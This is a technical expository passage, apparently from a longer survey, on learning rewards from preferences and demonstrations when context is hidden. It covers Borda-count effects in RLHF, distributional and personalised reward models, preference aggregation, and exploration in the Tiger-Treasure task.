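Much of the data used to train language models records people's choices rather than outcomes that can be checked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and repeat this with many people and prompts. They then fit a reward to the choices and train the model to give answers that score highly.

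The usual model of the judge is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ((r(a) − r(b))/α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

A judge comparing two answers is a Boltzmann expert making a single decision between two actions. No state follows the choice, so an answer's reward is also its long-run value, and a hidden context can only be a reward context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects the judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the criterion for judging. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, judges chose the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful answer in the other. A reward model trained on both parts does not get the criterion as input.

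### A single reward ranks by Borda count

The Borda count of an option is the average probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers it to another option:

BC(a) = average over b of P(a ≻ b)

The Borda count (BC) is named after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks option a above option b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). The theorem assumes a finite set of options, unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each option any value. It also requires either a small penalty on large rewards or data for which the best-fitting rewards are finite.

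The proof uses the condition for the best fit. With α = 1 and no penalty, the fitted reward r̂ satisfies, for every option a,

Σ_c≠a σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = Σ_c≠a P(a ≻ c)

The model therefore predicts as many wins for each option as the data contain. Suppose that a has the higher Borda count but r̂(a) is no higher than r̂(b). The model would then predict no more wins for a than for b, both against each other and against every third option. This contradicts the data, which contain more wins for a. The converse follows in the same way, and a penalty on large rewards does not affect the argument.

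### Sixty percent against forty

Suppose 60 percent of judges gain 5 from answer A over answer B, and the other 40 percent lose 50. On average, A is worse by 17 (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 50 = −17). At α = 1, the first group prefers A 99.3 percent of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 59.6 percent of the pooled comparisons. The fitted reward scores A higher than B by ln(0.596/0.404) = 0.39.

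Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, about a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly and hurts a few badly.

The strength of a preference affects the pooled choices only through the judges' mistakes. If α is above about 3.1, the first group chooses B often enough that B wins most comparisons, while the second group still rarely chooses A. The fitted reward then ranks the answers correctly.

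The problem is not simply that majorities outvote minorities. In another of their examples, most judges prefer the option with the higher average utility in every pair, but the Borda count still gives a different order:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of judges, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of judges, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
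| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Option a beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. Option b loses to a but beats c 90 percent of the time, which is enough to rank it first.

With three options, the data can at least show that a single reward does not fit. Under a single Bradley–Terry reward, the odds that a beats c equal the odds that a beats b times the odds that b beats c. Here those odds are 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1, so a should beat c 93 percent of the time, but it does so only 60 percent of the time. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies when a single Bradley–Terry reward can represent such data. With only two options, a single reward always can, so the 60/40 example would pass this check.

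Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count and average utility rank options in the same order if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's utility, as long as that distribution is not too unusual. Normally distributed noise qualifies. The condition fails in the Pell Grant example because opinions about the grants vary much more than opinions about other content.

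### The choice of pairs and the cost of pooling

The theorem assumes that every pair is equally common. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, also ranks by Borda count, and that its ranking can change with how often each answer is sampled. In the paper's example, two equally common types of user give three answers rewards of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second answer has the highest average, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first. If the third answer makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers, DPO ranks the second above the first, but at 4 percent it ranks the first above the second. The users' rewards are the same in both cases, and more data would not correct the ranking.

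Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility pooling can lose. They describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical user". Their measure, called distortion, is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each judge makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

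(1/2α) · (1 + exp(−1/α))/(1 − exp(−1/α))

At α = 0.2 this bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best average. When α is small, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the bound. That distortion can grow exponentially with 1/α when the trained model also has to stay close to the original, as is usual in practice. More consistent judges make the worst case worse, just as a more reliable expert increased the distortion in the two-route task.

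### Predicting a distribution of rewards

One remedy is to keep a record of the disagreement. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a distribution of rewards for each answer. In one version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b))/√(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to ten fixed reward values.

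They tested both on HH-RLHF with the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the prompts initially revealed the criterion. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63 percent of the time when it used the original criterion.

They then scored 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. The cautious versions below score an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution.

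| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer (%) | Picks the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal DPL | both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal DPL, cautious | both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical DPL | both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

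Predicting a distribution reduced failures only when the researchers also changed how they scored the answers. The cautious categorical model reduced failures from 47 to 25, while the cautious normal model reduced them only to 38, a drop that could be due to chance.

DPL also detected the mixture of criteria. The visible answer explained 89 percent of the variance in reward when normal DPL trained on helpfulness alone, 77 percent when it trained on harmlessness alone, and 53 percent when it trained on both.

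However, DPL does not recover what each group wants. In the 60/40 example, the normal version learns only that the difference in means is 0.24 times the combined standard deviation, so it still gives A the higher average score. Caution also lowers the score of answers that people disagree about, which helps against jailbreaks but could further reduce the score of advice on Pell Grants.

### Inferring the type of user

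If the data show which comparisons came from the same person, the learner can try to infer that person's type. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do this with an encoder that reads a few of a user's comparisons, C, and produces a normal distribution q(θ | C) over a latent type θ. A reward network r(a, θ) then scores answers for that type. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains both networks to maximise

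E_q[log P(y | a, b, θ)] − KL(q(θ | C) ‖ p(θ))

where y is the user's choice between a and b. This is a variational objective like the one for BIG's encoder, but it includes the choice probabilities that BIG's left out.

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two datasets with simulated users. In Pets, two users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but not on the order of the middle two. In a modified version of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers, each type of user judged by one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the percentage of choices that models based on GPT-2 predicted correctly:

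| Method | Pets, disputed pairs | Pets, all pairs | UltraFeedback, two types | UltraFeedback, four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 63.3 | 94.9 | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| DPL | 70.6 | 95.0 | 49.6 | 52.9 |
| VPL | 100 | 100 | 74.8 | 61.5 |

With the larger Llama 2 model and two types, VPL scored 76.4 percent, while a single reward scored 47.2 percent. On UltraFeedback, VPL needed answers to two to eight questions from a fixed set, and it still outperformed the other methods when a quarter of these answers were wrong.

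The size of the gain is weak evidence of how much VPL would help real users, because Poddar and colleagues removed the UltraFeedback pairs on which all users agreed. With two opposed types of user, a single reward could hardly do better than chance on the remaining pairs. But the gain appears to come from the inferred type and not from the larger network, since VPL did no better than a single reward when all users had the same preferences or when half of the answers given to the encoder were wrong.

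In simulated robot tasks, VPL reached the same performance with half as many questions when it chose those expected to reveal the most about θ. In these tasks, the learned rewards differed widely in scale between users, which made it hard to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that state to a randomly chosen alternative. This is a Borda count for one person, and it preserves that person's ranking of states. But averaging these scores over all users would give the pooled Borda count again, even after VPL had inferred the types.

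### How many comparisons each person must make

As with drivers who make only one trip, a single comparison from each judge cannot show that the judges differ, but a second comparison of the same pair can. In the 60/40 example, judges choose A twice 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 35.5 percent if they were all alike. (Separating K types again takes 2K − 1 comparisons per judge.)

Separating types of judge is not enough to rank options by average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies judges who each compare the same two options, A and B, d times on one task. Let p be a judge's probability of choosing A. The comparisons can determine at most the averages of p, p², …, pᵈ across judges. But a judge's difference in utility between A and B is α ln(p/(1 − p)), where α is a scale factor, and this is not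 a polynomial in p. Two populations can therefore have the same d averages even though A has the higher average utility in one and B has the higher average utility in the other.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. Halving the gap therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. Estimating each judge's utilities within their known limits and averaging them instead requires a number of repeats that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ². Another of their methods draws the number of repeats at random for each judge, so most judges make only a few. In one set of simulations, this method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per judge.

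These results assume that α is known and that repeated answers are independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice may remember their first answer. The data may also be too sparse. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average.

The required number also depends heavily on α. In the 60/40 example, the average favours B only if the second group loses more than 7.5. A judge who lost exactly 7.5 would choose A about once in 1,800 comparisons, so the learner would need thousands of comparisons from that group to establish that its loss is large enough, although two per judge are enough to show that the groups differ.

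Extra comparisons help only if the method uses the fact that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF when each judge makes several comparisons. By contrast, Shirali and colleagues use a second comparison from the same user to approximately correct DPO.

### Personalised reward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods reduce what the learner has to infer about each person. LoRe, a 2025 method that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, gives user u the reward

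r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers representing prompt x and answer y, the K columns of V are reward directions that all users share, and w_u contains user u's K weights. For a new user, only the weights are unknown. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups users into prototypes to help with new users who have given little feedback. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) infers a latent variable as VPL does, but gives it less influence on the reward when the evidence about the user is weak.

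The experiments often use far more data per person than Chatbot Arena had. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains with 100 or 150 comparisons from each known user and adapts to new users with 50, amounts it treats as limited feedback.

A learner may not need to know a user's whole reward. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users help a learner find each user's best answer, so only errors that would change that answer matter. Evaluations also need a control without personal information, as in the Arctic study. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes one, comparing reward models with and without a summary of the user's preferences.

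### Whose preferences count

Suppose the learner has inferred both groups in the 60/40 example perfectly. A chatbot that can recognise its user's group can give A to one group and B to the other. If it must give everyone the same answer, someone still has to decide between A, which most people prefer, and B, which has the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can do harm by giving little weight to extreme preferences, as with the Pell Grants, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

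Shirali and colleagues argue for the average. They prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives the same ranking for every reward that fits the comparisons. The ranking can change under a rule that picks the best answer for whoever is worst off. If B is worth 0 to everyone, this rule picks B, because A gives the second group −50. Subtracting 100 from both of the first group's rewards changes nobody's choices, but the worst-off judges now get −95 from A and −100 from B, so the rule picks A.

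The theorem does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight people equally, but the result then depends on whom the developer asks. With equal weights, A has the higher average only if more than 91 percent of the judges belong to the group that gains from it. The admissions chatbot's developers asked their customers, who were mostly well off.

Weighting the groups equally also requires a common scale, and a wrong temperature distorts that scale, as it did for the careless driver. If the second group's temperature were 0.1 instead of the assumed 1, its loss would be 5 instead of 50, and the average would favour A by 1. More comparisons of A and B would not reveal the mistake.

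## Using the learned reward when the context stays hidden

The agents considered so far could see the context, as the expert did, but a deployed agent often cannot. It then needs a single policy for all contexts and has to decide which reward and transition probabilities to plan with. Averaging a correctly learned reward over contexts is sometimes the right way to plan, even though averaging over contexts during learning could produce a wrong reward.

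### When the mean reward is enough

Suppose that the contexts change only the reward and that the agent never gets any evidence about θ. Its policy π cannot depend on θ, and because the contexts share their dynamics, π produces the same distribution of trajectories in each of them. The expected return is therefore

Σ_θ p(θ) E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, θ)] = E_π[Σₜ γᵗ r̄(sₜ, aₜ)], where r̄(s, a) = Σ_θ p(θ) r(s, a, θ)

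The return is linear in the reward, so the sum over contexts can move inside the expectation, and the best single policy maximises the return under the mean reward r̄. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same step for a learner that is uncertain about a single reward. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimises the Bayesian regret, which is the expected shortfall from the best policy for the true reward.

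This is a mean of the contexts' true rewards, which can differ from the reward fitted to pooled behaviour. Return to the two kinds of driver, with both routes always open, and suppose an automated taxi now carries them as passengers without knowing which kind it has. Nine in ten dislike s₁ by 1. The others dislike s₂, but this time by 12. Going left then costs 0.9 on average and going right costs 1.2, so the taxi should go left. In the pooled demonstrations at α = 0.5, however, people go left on only 20.7 percent of trips. A context-blind learner infers r₁ − r₂ = −0.671 and sends the taxi right. (Borda count and average utility disagreed for the same reason.)

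Latent inference can supply the separate rewards, but they must share a scale before they can be averaged. A wrong temperature distorts that scale, as it did for the groups of judges. Shaping terms in the rewards do no harm, because their mean is also a shaping term.

### Evidence that arrives during the episode

The mean reward is not enough once the agent can learn something about θ. Suppose the taxi carries the same passenger twice, and the passenger mentions a preference after the first trip. An agent with only r̄ goes left both times and earns 2.2 on average. An agent with both rewards also goes left first, earning 1.1 on average, but then takes the passenger's preferred route and earns 2. After a history h, the agent should use the mean reward under p(θ | h), which it cannot compute from r̄.

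Dynamics contexts add a further difficulty because, as *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (2012) points out, a policy's value is linear in the reward but nonlinear in the transition probabilities. An agent can still use averaged dynamics for a single trip in the two-route task. If P(open) = 0.1 and the agent doesn't know the context, going left is worth 0.2 and going right is worth 1. The same average misled the learner because the expert it was modelling knew the context.

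Averaged dynamics can fail when the left route stays open or closed across several trips. Under them, each left turn has an independent 10 percent chance of success, so the agent always goes right and earns 10 in ten trips. An agent that tries the left route once, and keeps using it if it works, earns 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1 on average. With nine trips or fewer, trying the left route gains nothing.

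### The imitation gap

An agent could also ignore rewards and copy the expert. The imitation gap is the loss from copying an expert who saw something the learner cannot see. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for having no gap: given what the copier observes, the rest of what the expert observes must not affect the expert's actions. When it does affect them, the copier ends up with an average over contexts,

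π(a | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) π_E(a | s, θ)

where π_E is the expert's policy. *Racing the Clock* (2026), which trains agents to search for objects, measures the gap through this average. The method of Shao and colleagues for filtering out hidden noise aims at a similar average.

In the two-route task at P(open) = 0.1, a copier goes left on 19.5 percent of single trips regardless of the context, and earns 0.84. An agent that plans with the correct reward always goes right and earns 1. The expert earns slightly less, 0.98, because it sometimes errs. The expert demonstrated going right in this task, but in other cases the agent needs a behaviour that the expert never shows.

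### An expert who never listens

Tiger-Treasure, a two-door task from Vuorio and colleagues, is such a case. The gold is worth 10, the tiger −100 and each listen −1. The expert never needs to listen.

If listening always reveals the tiger, Vuorio and colleagues give a return of −45γ for copying the expert and 10γ − 1 for listening first. The two expressions start discounting at different times. If both start when the agent makes its first move, the second should be γ(10γ − 1). At γ = 0.99, this correction lowers the return for listening first only from 8.9 to 8.8, while copying returns about −45.

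The demonstrations give only an upper bound on the reward for listening. An expert who can see the gold would listen only if the reward for doing so made up for the delay in collecting the gold. The expert never listens, so the reward for a listen must be less than 10(1 − γ), or 0.1. Rewards of −0.1 and −50 would produce the same demonstrations. Inferring the context of every episode perfectly would not narrow this range, because the expert has no use for the information in any context.

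A less reliable expert would be more informative. At α = 0.5, a Boltzmann expert would listen by mistake on about 10 percent of its first moves, and one could infer the penalty for listening from the exact frequency. Vuorio and colleagues assume α = 0.01 in their experiments, and at that value such mistakes almost never happen.

The same problem affects the tiger's reward. An expert who always finds the gold shows that the gold is better than the tiger, but not how much better. The agent needs to know how much better to decide how certain it should be before opening a door. If the tiger's reward is −100, opening a door has a positive expected value only when the agent is at least 91 percent sure of finding gold there, but if the reward is −10, it only needs to be more than 50 percent sure.

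### A prior on the cost of exploration

BIG, whose first stage fits a reward with latent inference, fills this gap with the designer's assumptions. It rescales the learned reward to a range [r_min, r_max], which Vuorio and colleagues set to [−100, 10]. They describe these bounds as arbitrary but chosen to reflect how bad failure is.

The designer then lists the states in which the agent may explore. In Tiger-Treasure these are the two states the agent enters after hearing the tiger on one side or the other. BIG replaces the learned rewards of these states with k·r_max, and the designer chooses a prior over k. The true reward of −1 corresponds to k = −0.1.

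Only the prior's mean, k*, affects the best policy. The agent never observes a reward, so it cannot learn more about k, and the linearity argument applies. For example, a uniform prior on k between −0.2 and 0 leads to the same behaviour as knowing that k is −0.1. For the same reason, the agent needs only the mean of the posterior over the reward parameters ω.

### Planning with a changing belief

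The agent does learn about θ, from where its actions lead. BIG's last stage therefore plans in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which treats the agent's belief about the context, b(θ), as part of the state:

1. The belief starts at the prior, p(θ).
2. For each action, the agent predicts the next state by averaging over its current belief: p(s′ | s, b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) p(s′ | s, a, θ).
3. For each next state that could follow, it works out what it would then believe: b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) p(s′ | s, a, θ).
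4. It picks the action with the highest long-run value, counting the value of acting on the new belief:

Q(s, b, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, b, a) max_a′ Q(s′, b′, a′)

Here r̂ is the mean reward from the earlier stages. Planning with averaged dynamics omits the third step, so it ignores the value of the information an action provides. In the ten-trip example, the third step changes the agent's belief that the left route is open from 0.1 to either 1 or 0 after one left turn.

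The update leaves out the probabilities of the agent's own choices because the agent, unlike an expert, chooses without seeing the context. If it treated its own right turn as an expert's, its belief that the left route is open would fall from 0.1 to 0.015, even though it had learned nothing about the route. Shao and colleagues describe earlier work that calls this kind of error a causal delusion.

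### How much the agent listens

In the experiments, listening pointed to the correct door 85 percent of the time. One listen is not enough to justify opening a door, since 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The best policy is to keep listening until the reports for one door outnumber those for the other by a certain lead. Without discounting, the assumed cost affects this policy as follows:

| Prior mean k* | Assumed reward per listen | Lead needed | Average number of listens | Finds the gold (%) | True average return |
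|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | −45 |
| −1 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 85 | −7.5 |
| −0.5 | −5 | 2 | 2.7 | 97.0 | 4.0 |
| −0.1 (true) | −1 | 3 | 4.2 | 99.5 | 5.2 |
| −0.02 | −0.2 | 4 | 5.7 | 99.9 | 4.2 |

A moderate error in the prior lowers the return only a little here. Overstating the penalty for listening fivefold lowers the return from 5.2 to 4.0, and understating it fivefold lowers the return to 4.2. Overstating it tenfold makes the agent open a door after a single report, and the agent then meets the tiger 15 percent of the time.

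Vuorio and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with uniform priors over k and averaged the results across 10 seeds. As k* rose, the agents listened more and found the gold more often. At k* = 1, they listened forever. Vuorio and colleagues take this as evidence that BIG learns the best policy for whatever prior it receives. It also means BIG will not correct a bad prior.

Vuorio and colleagues allow any k below 1, reasoning that listening is then still worth less than the gold. But the agent can collect the gold only once, while it can listen again and again. With their discount factor of 0.99, listening forever at 0.1 per step is worth 10, as much as the gold, so an optimal agent should never open a door once k* reaches 0.01. The expert's choice not to listen had already ruled out such values. Their agents still opened doors at values of k* closer to 1, possibly because of rewards collected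 after the door opens or limits of the training.

### The gridworld test

They also tested BIG in a gridworld where the agent walks to one of two doors and can listen in any cell. After each visit to the gold or the tiger, the agent returns to the maze for another round. They used 8 seeds to compare an agent trained on BIG's reward with one trained on a reward they wrote by hand.

With a suitable k*, BIG's agent did about as well as the one with the handwritten reward. Setting k* too high or too low made it listen too much or too little, but a range of values in between worked. Without the exploration prior, the agent began by choosing a door at random. Opening the wrong door does less harm here than in the original task, because opening either door shows the agent where the gold is for later rounds, and BIG's rescaled reward ranges from −0.05 to 1.

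The gridworld gives little evidence about whether BIG can infer rewards from images, though Vuorio and colleagues present it as evidence that BIG handles them. The main text describes pixel observations, but according to the appendix, the state consists of coordinates and the result of listening, encoded as indicator variables, and the reward has a separate feature for every state.

The larger obstacle is obtaining the list of exploration states. In both tasks the designers knew it because they had built the listening action. A robot in a kitchen would need to know which unfamiliar actions are safe to try, but the demonstrations show only what the expert did. Vuorio and colleagues suggest looking at other policies that are safe but not expert, and leave this to future work.

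### Demonstrations from an expert who sees less

Another way to close the gap is to hide the context from the expert too. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to steer a robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes, while software masked the hole's shape in their camera images. The demonstrators had to explore to find the fit, and the robot copied their actions without needing a reward.

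After demonstrations with two shapes, a square and a star, they tested the robot on two new ones:

| What the demonstrators saw | Demonstrators' success (%) | Robot, plus-shaped peg (%) | Robot, elliptical peg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 20 | 17 |
| Images with moderate noise | 96 | 96 | 79 |
| Images with heavy noise | 58 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole masked | 100 | 100 | 96 |

In a maze game, blindfolded players took 51.6 steps on average and fully informed players took 28.6. A policy trained on informed players' games still did badly on new mazes when it was given enough extra games to match the total number of steps, so the gain from using blindfolded players' games did not come from having more data. Zisselman and colleagues also prove an error bound with a term that grows as √(I/m), where I is the amount of information the demonstrator has about the task and m is the number of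 tasks demonstrated. Halving the information reduces that term as much as doubling the number of tasks.

These experiments are good evidence that blindfolded people demonstrate useful exploration, but they did not test a hidden context, since the robot saw the unmasked images. The approach should still suit Tiger-Treasure. An expert who couldn't see the gold would have to listen, and its demonstrations would then provide evidence about the cost of listening, which the designer otherwise has to guess. If the expert always waited for a lead of three, a learner who knew the values of the gold and the tiger could infer that a listen costs between 0.34 and 1.75. Choosing the blindfold is difficult, because the expert won't explore if it hides too little and will wander if it hides too much, as with the heavy noise.

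When the expert is itself a trained policy, researchers can restrict the information it acts on during training. Mammadov and colleagues train one network to encode what the teacher observes and another to encode what the student observes, and they train the two codes to match. The teacher learns to act from its code alone, so the student can use the same policy. They also keep the teacher's rewards from influencing the encoders, because the codes would otherwise include information that only the teacher has. Such a teacher could learn to listen for the tiger, but only because its training includes the true reward, which a learner with only demonstrations lacks.

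Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, keep the fully informed expert but have the student act first on its own. The expert then shows what it would do in the same context, and the student learns to copy it given the history of its own attempts. In their example, one of three doors is correct and stays correct across attempts. After the student fails at the first door, the expert's demonstrations lead only to the other two, so the student learns not to return to the first. It finds the correct door in two attempts on average, compared with three for a student that picks at random each time.

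In a simulated peg-insertion task, the student succeeded about 78 percent of the time with only a wrist camera, compared with 90 percent for the fully informed expert. The student copies actions rather than maximising a reward, but the histories it learns from include rewards. The method needs an expert that can act in every context the student trains in.

It would not solve Tiger-Treasure either. Searching the doors works because an informed expert also opens doors, though always the correct one. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that their student cannot reduce its uncertainty when getting the information requires something the experts never do. No expert in Tiger-Treasure listens, so the student would open its first door at random and meet the tiger half the time.
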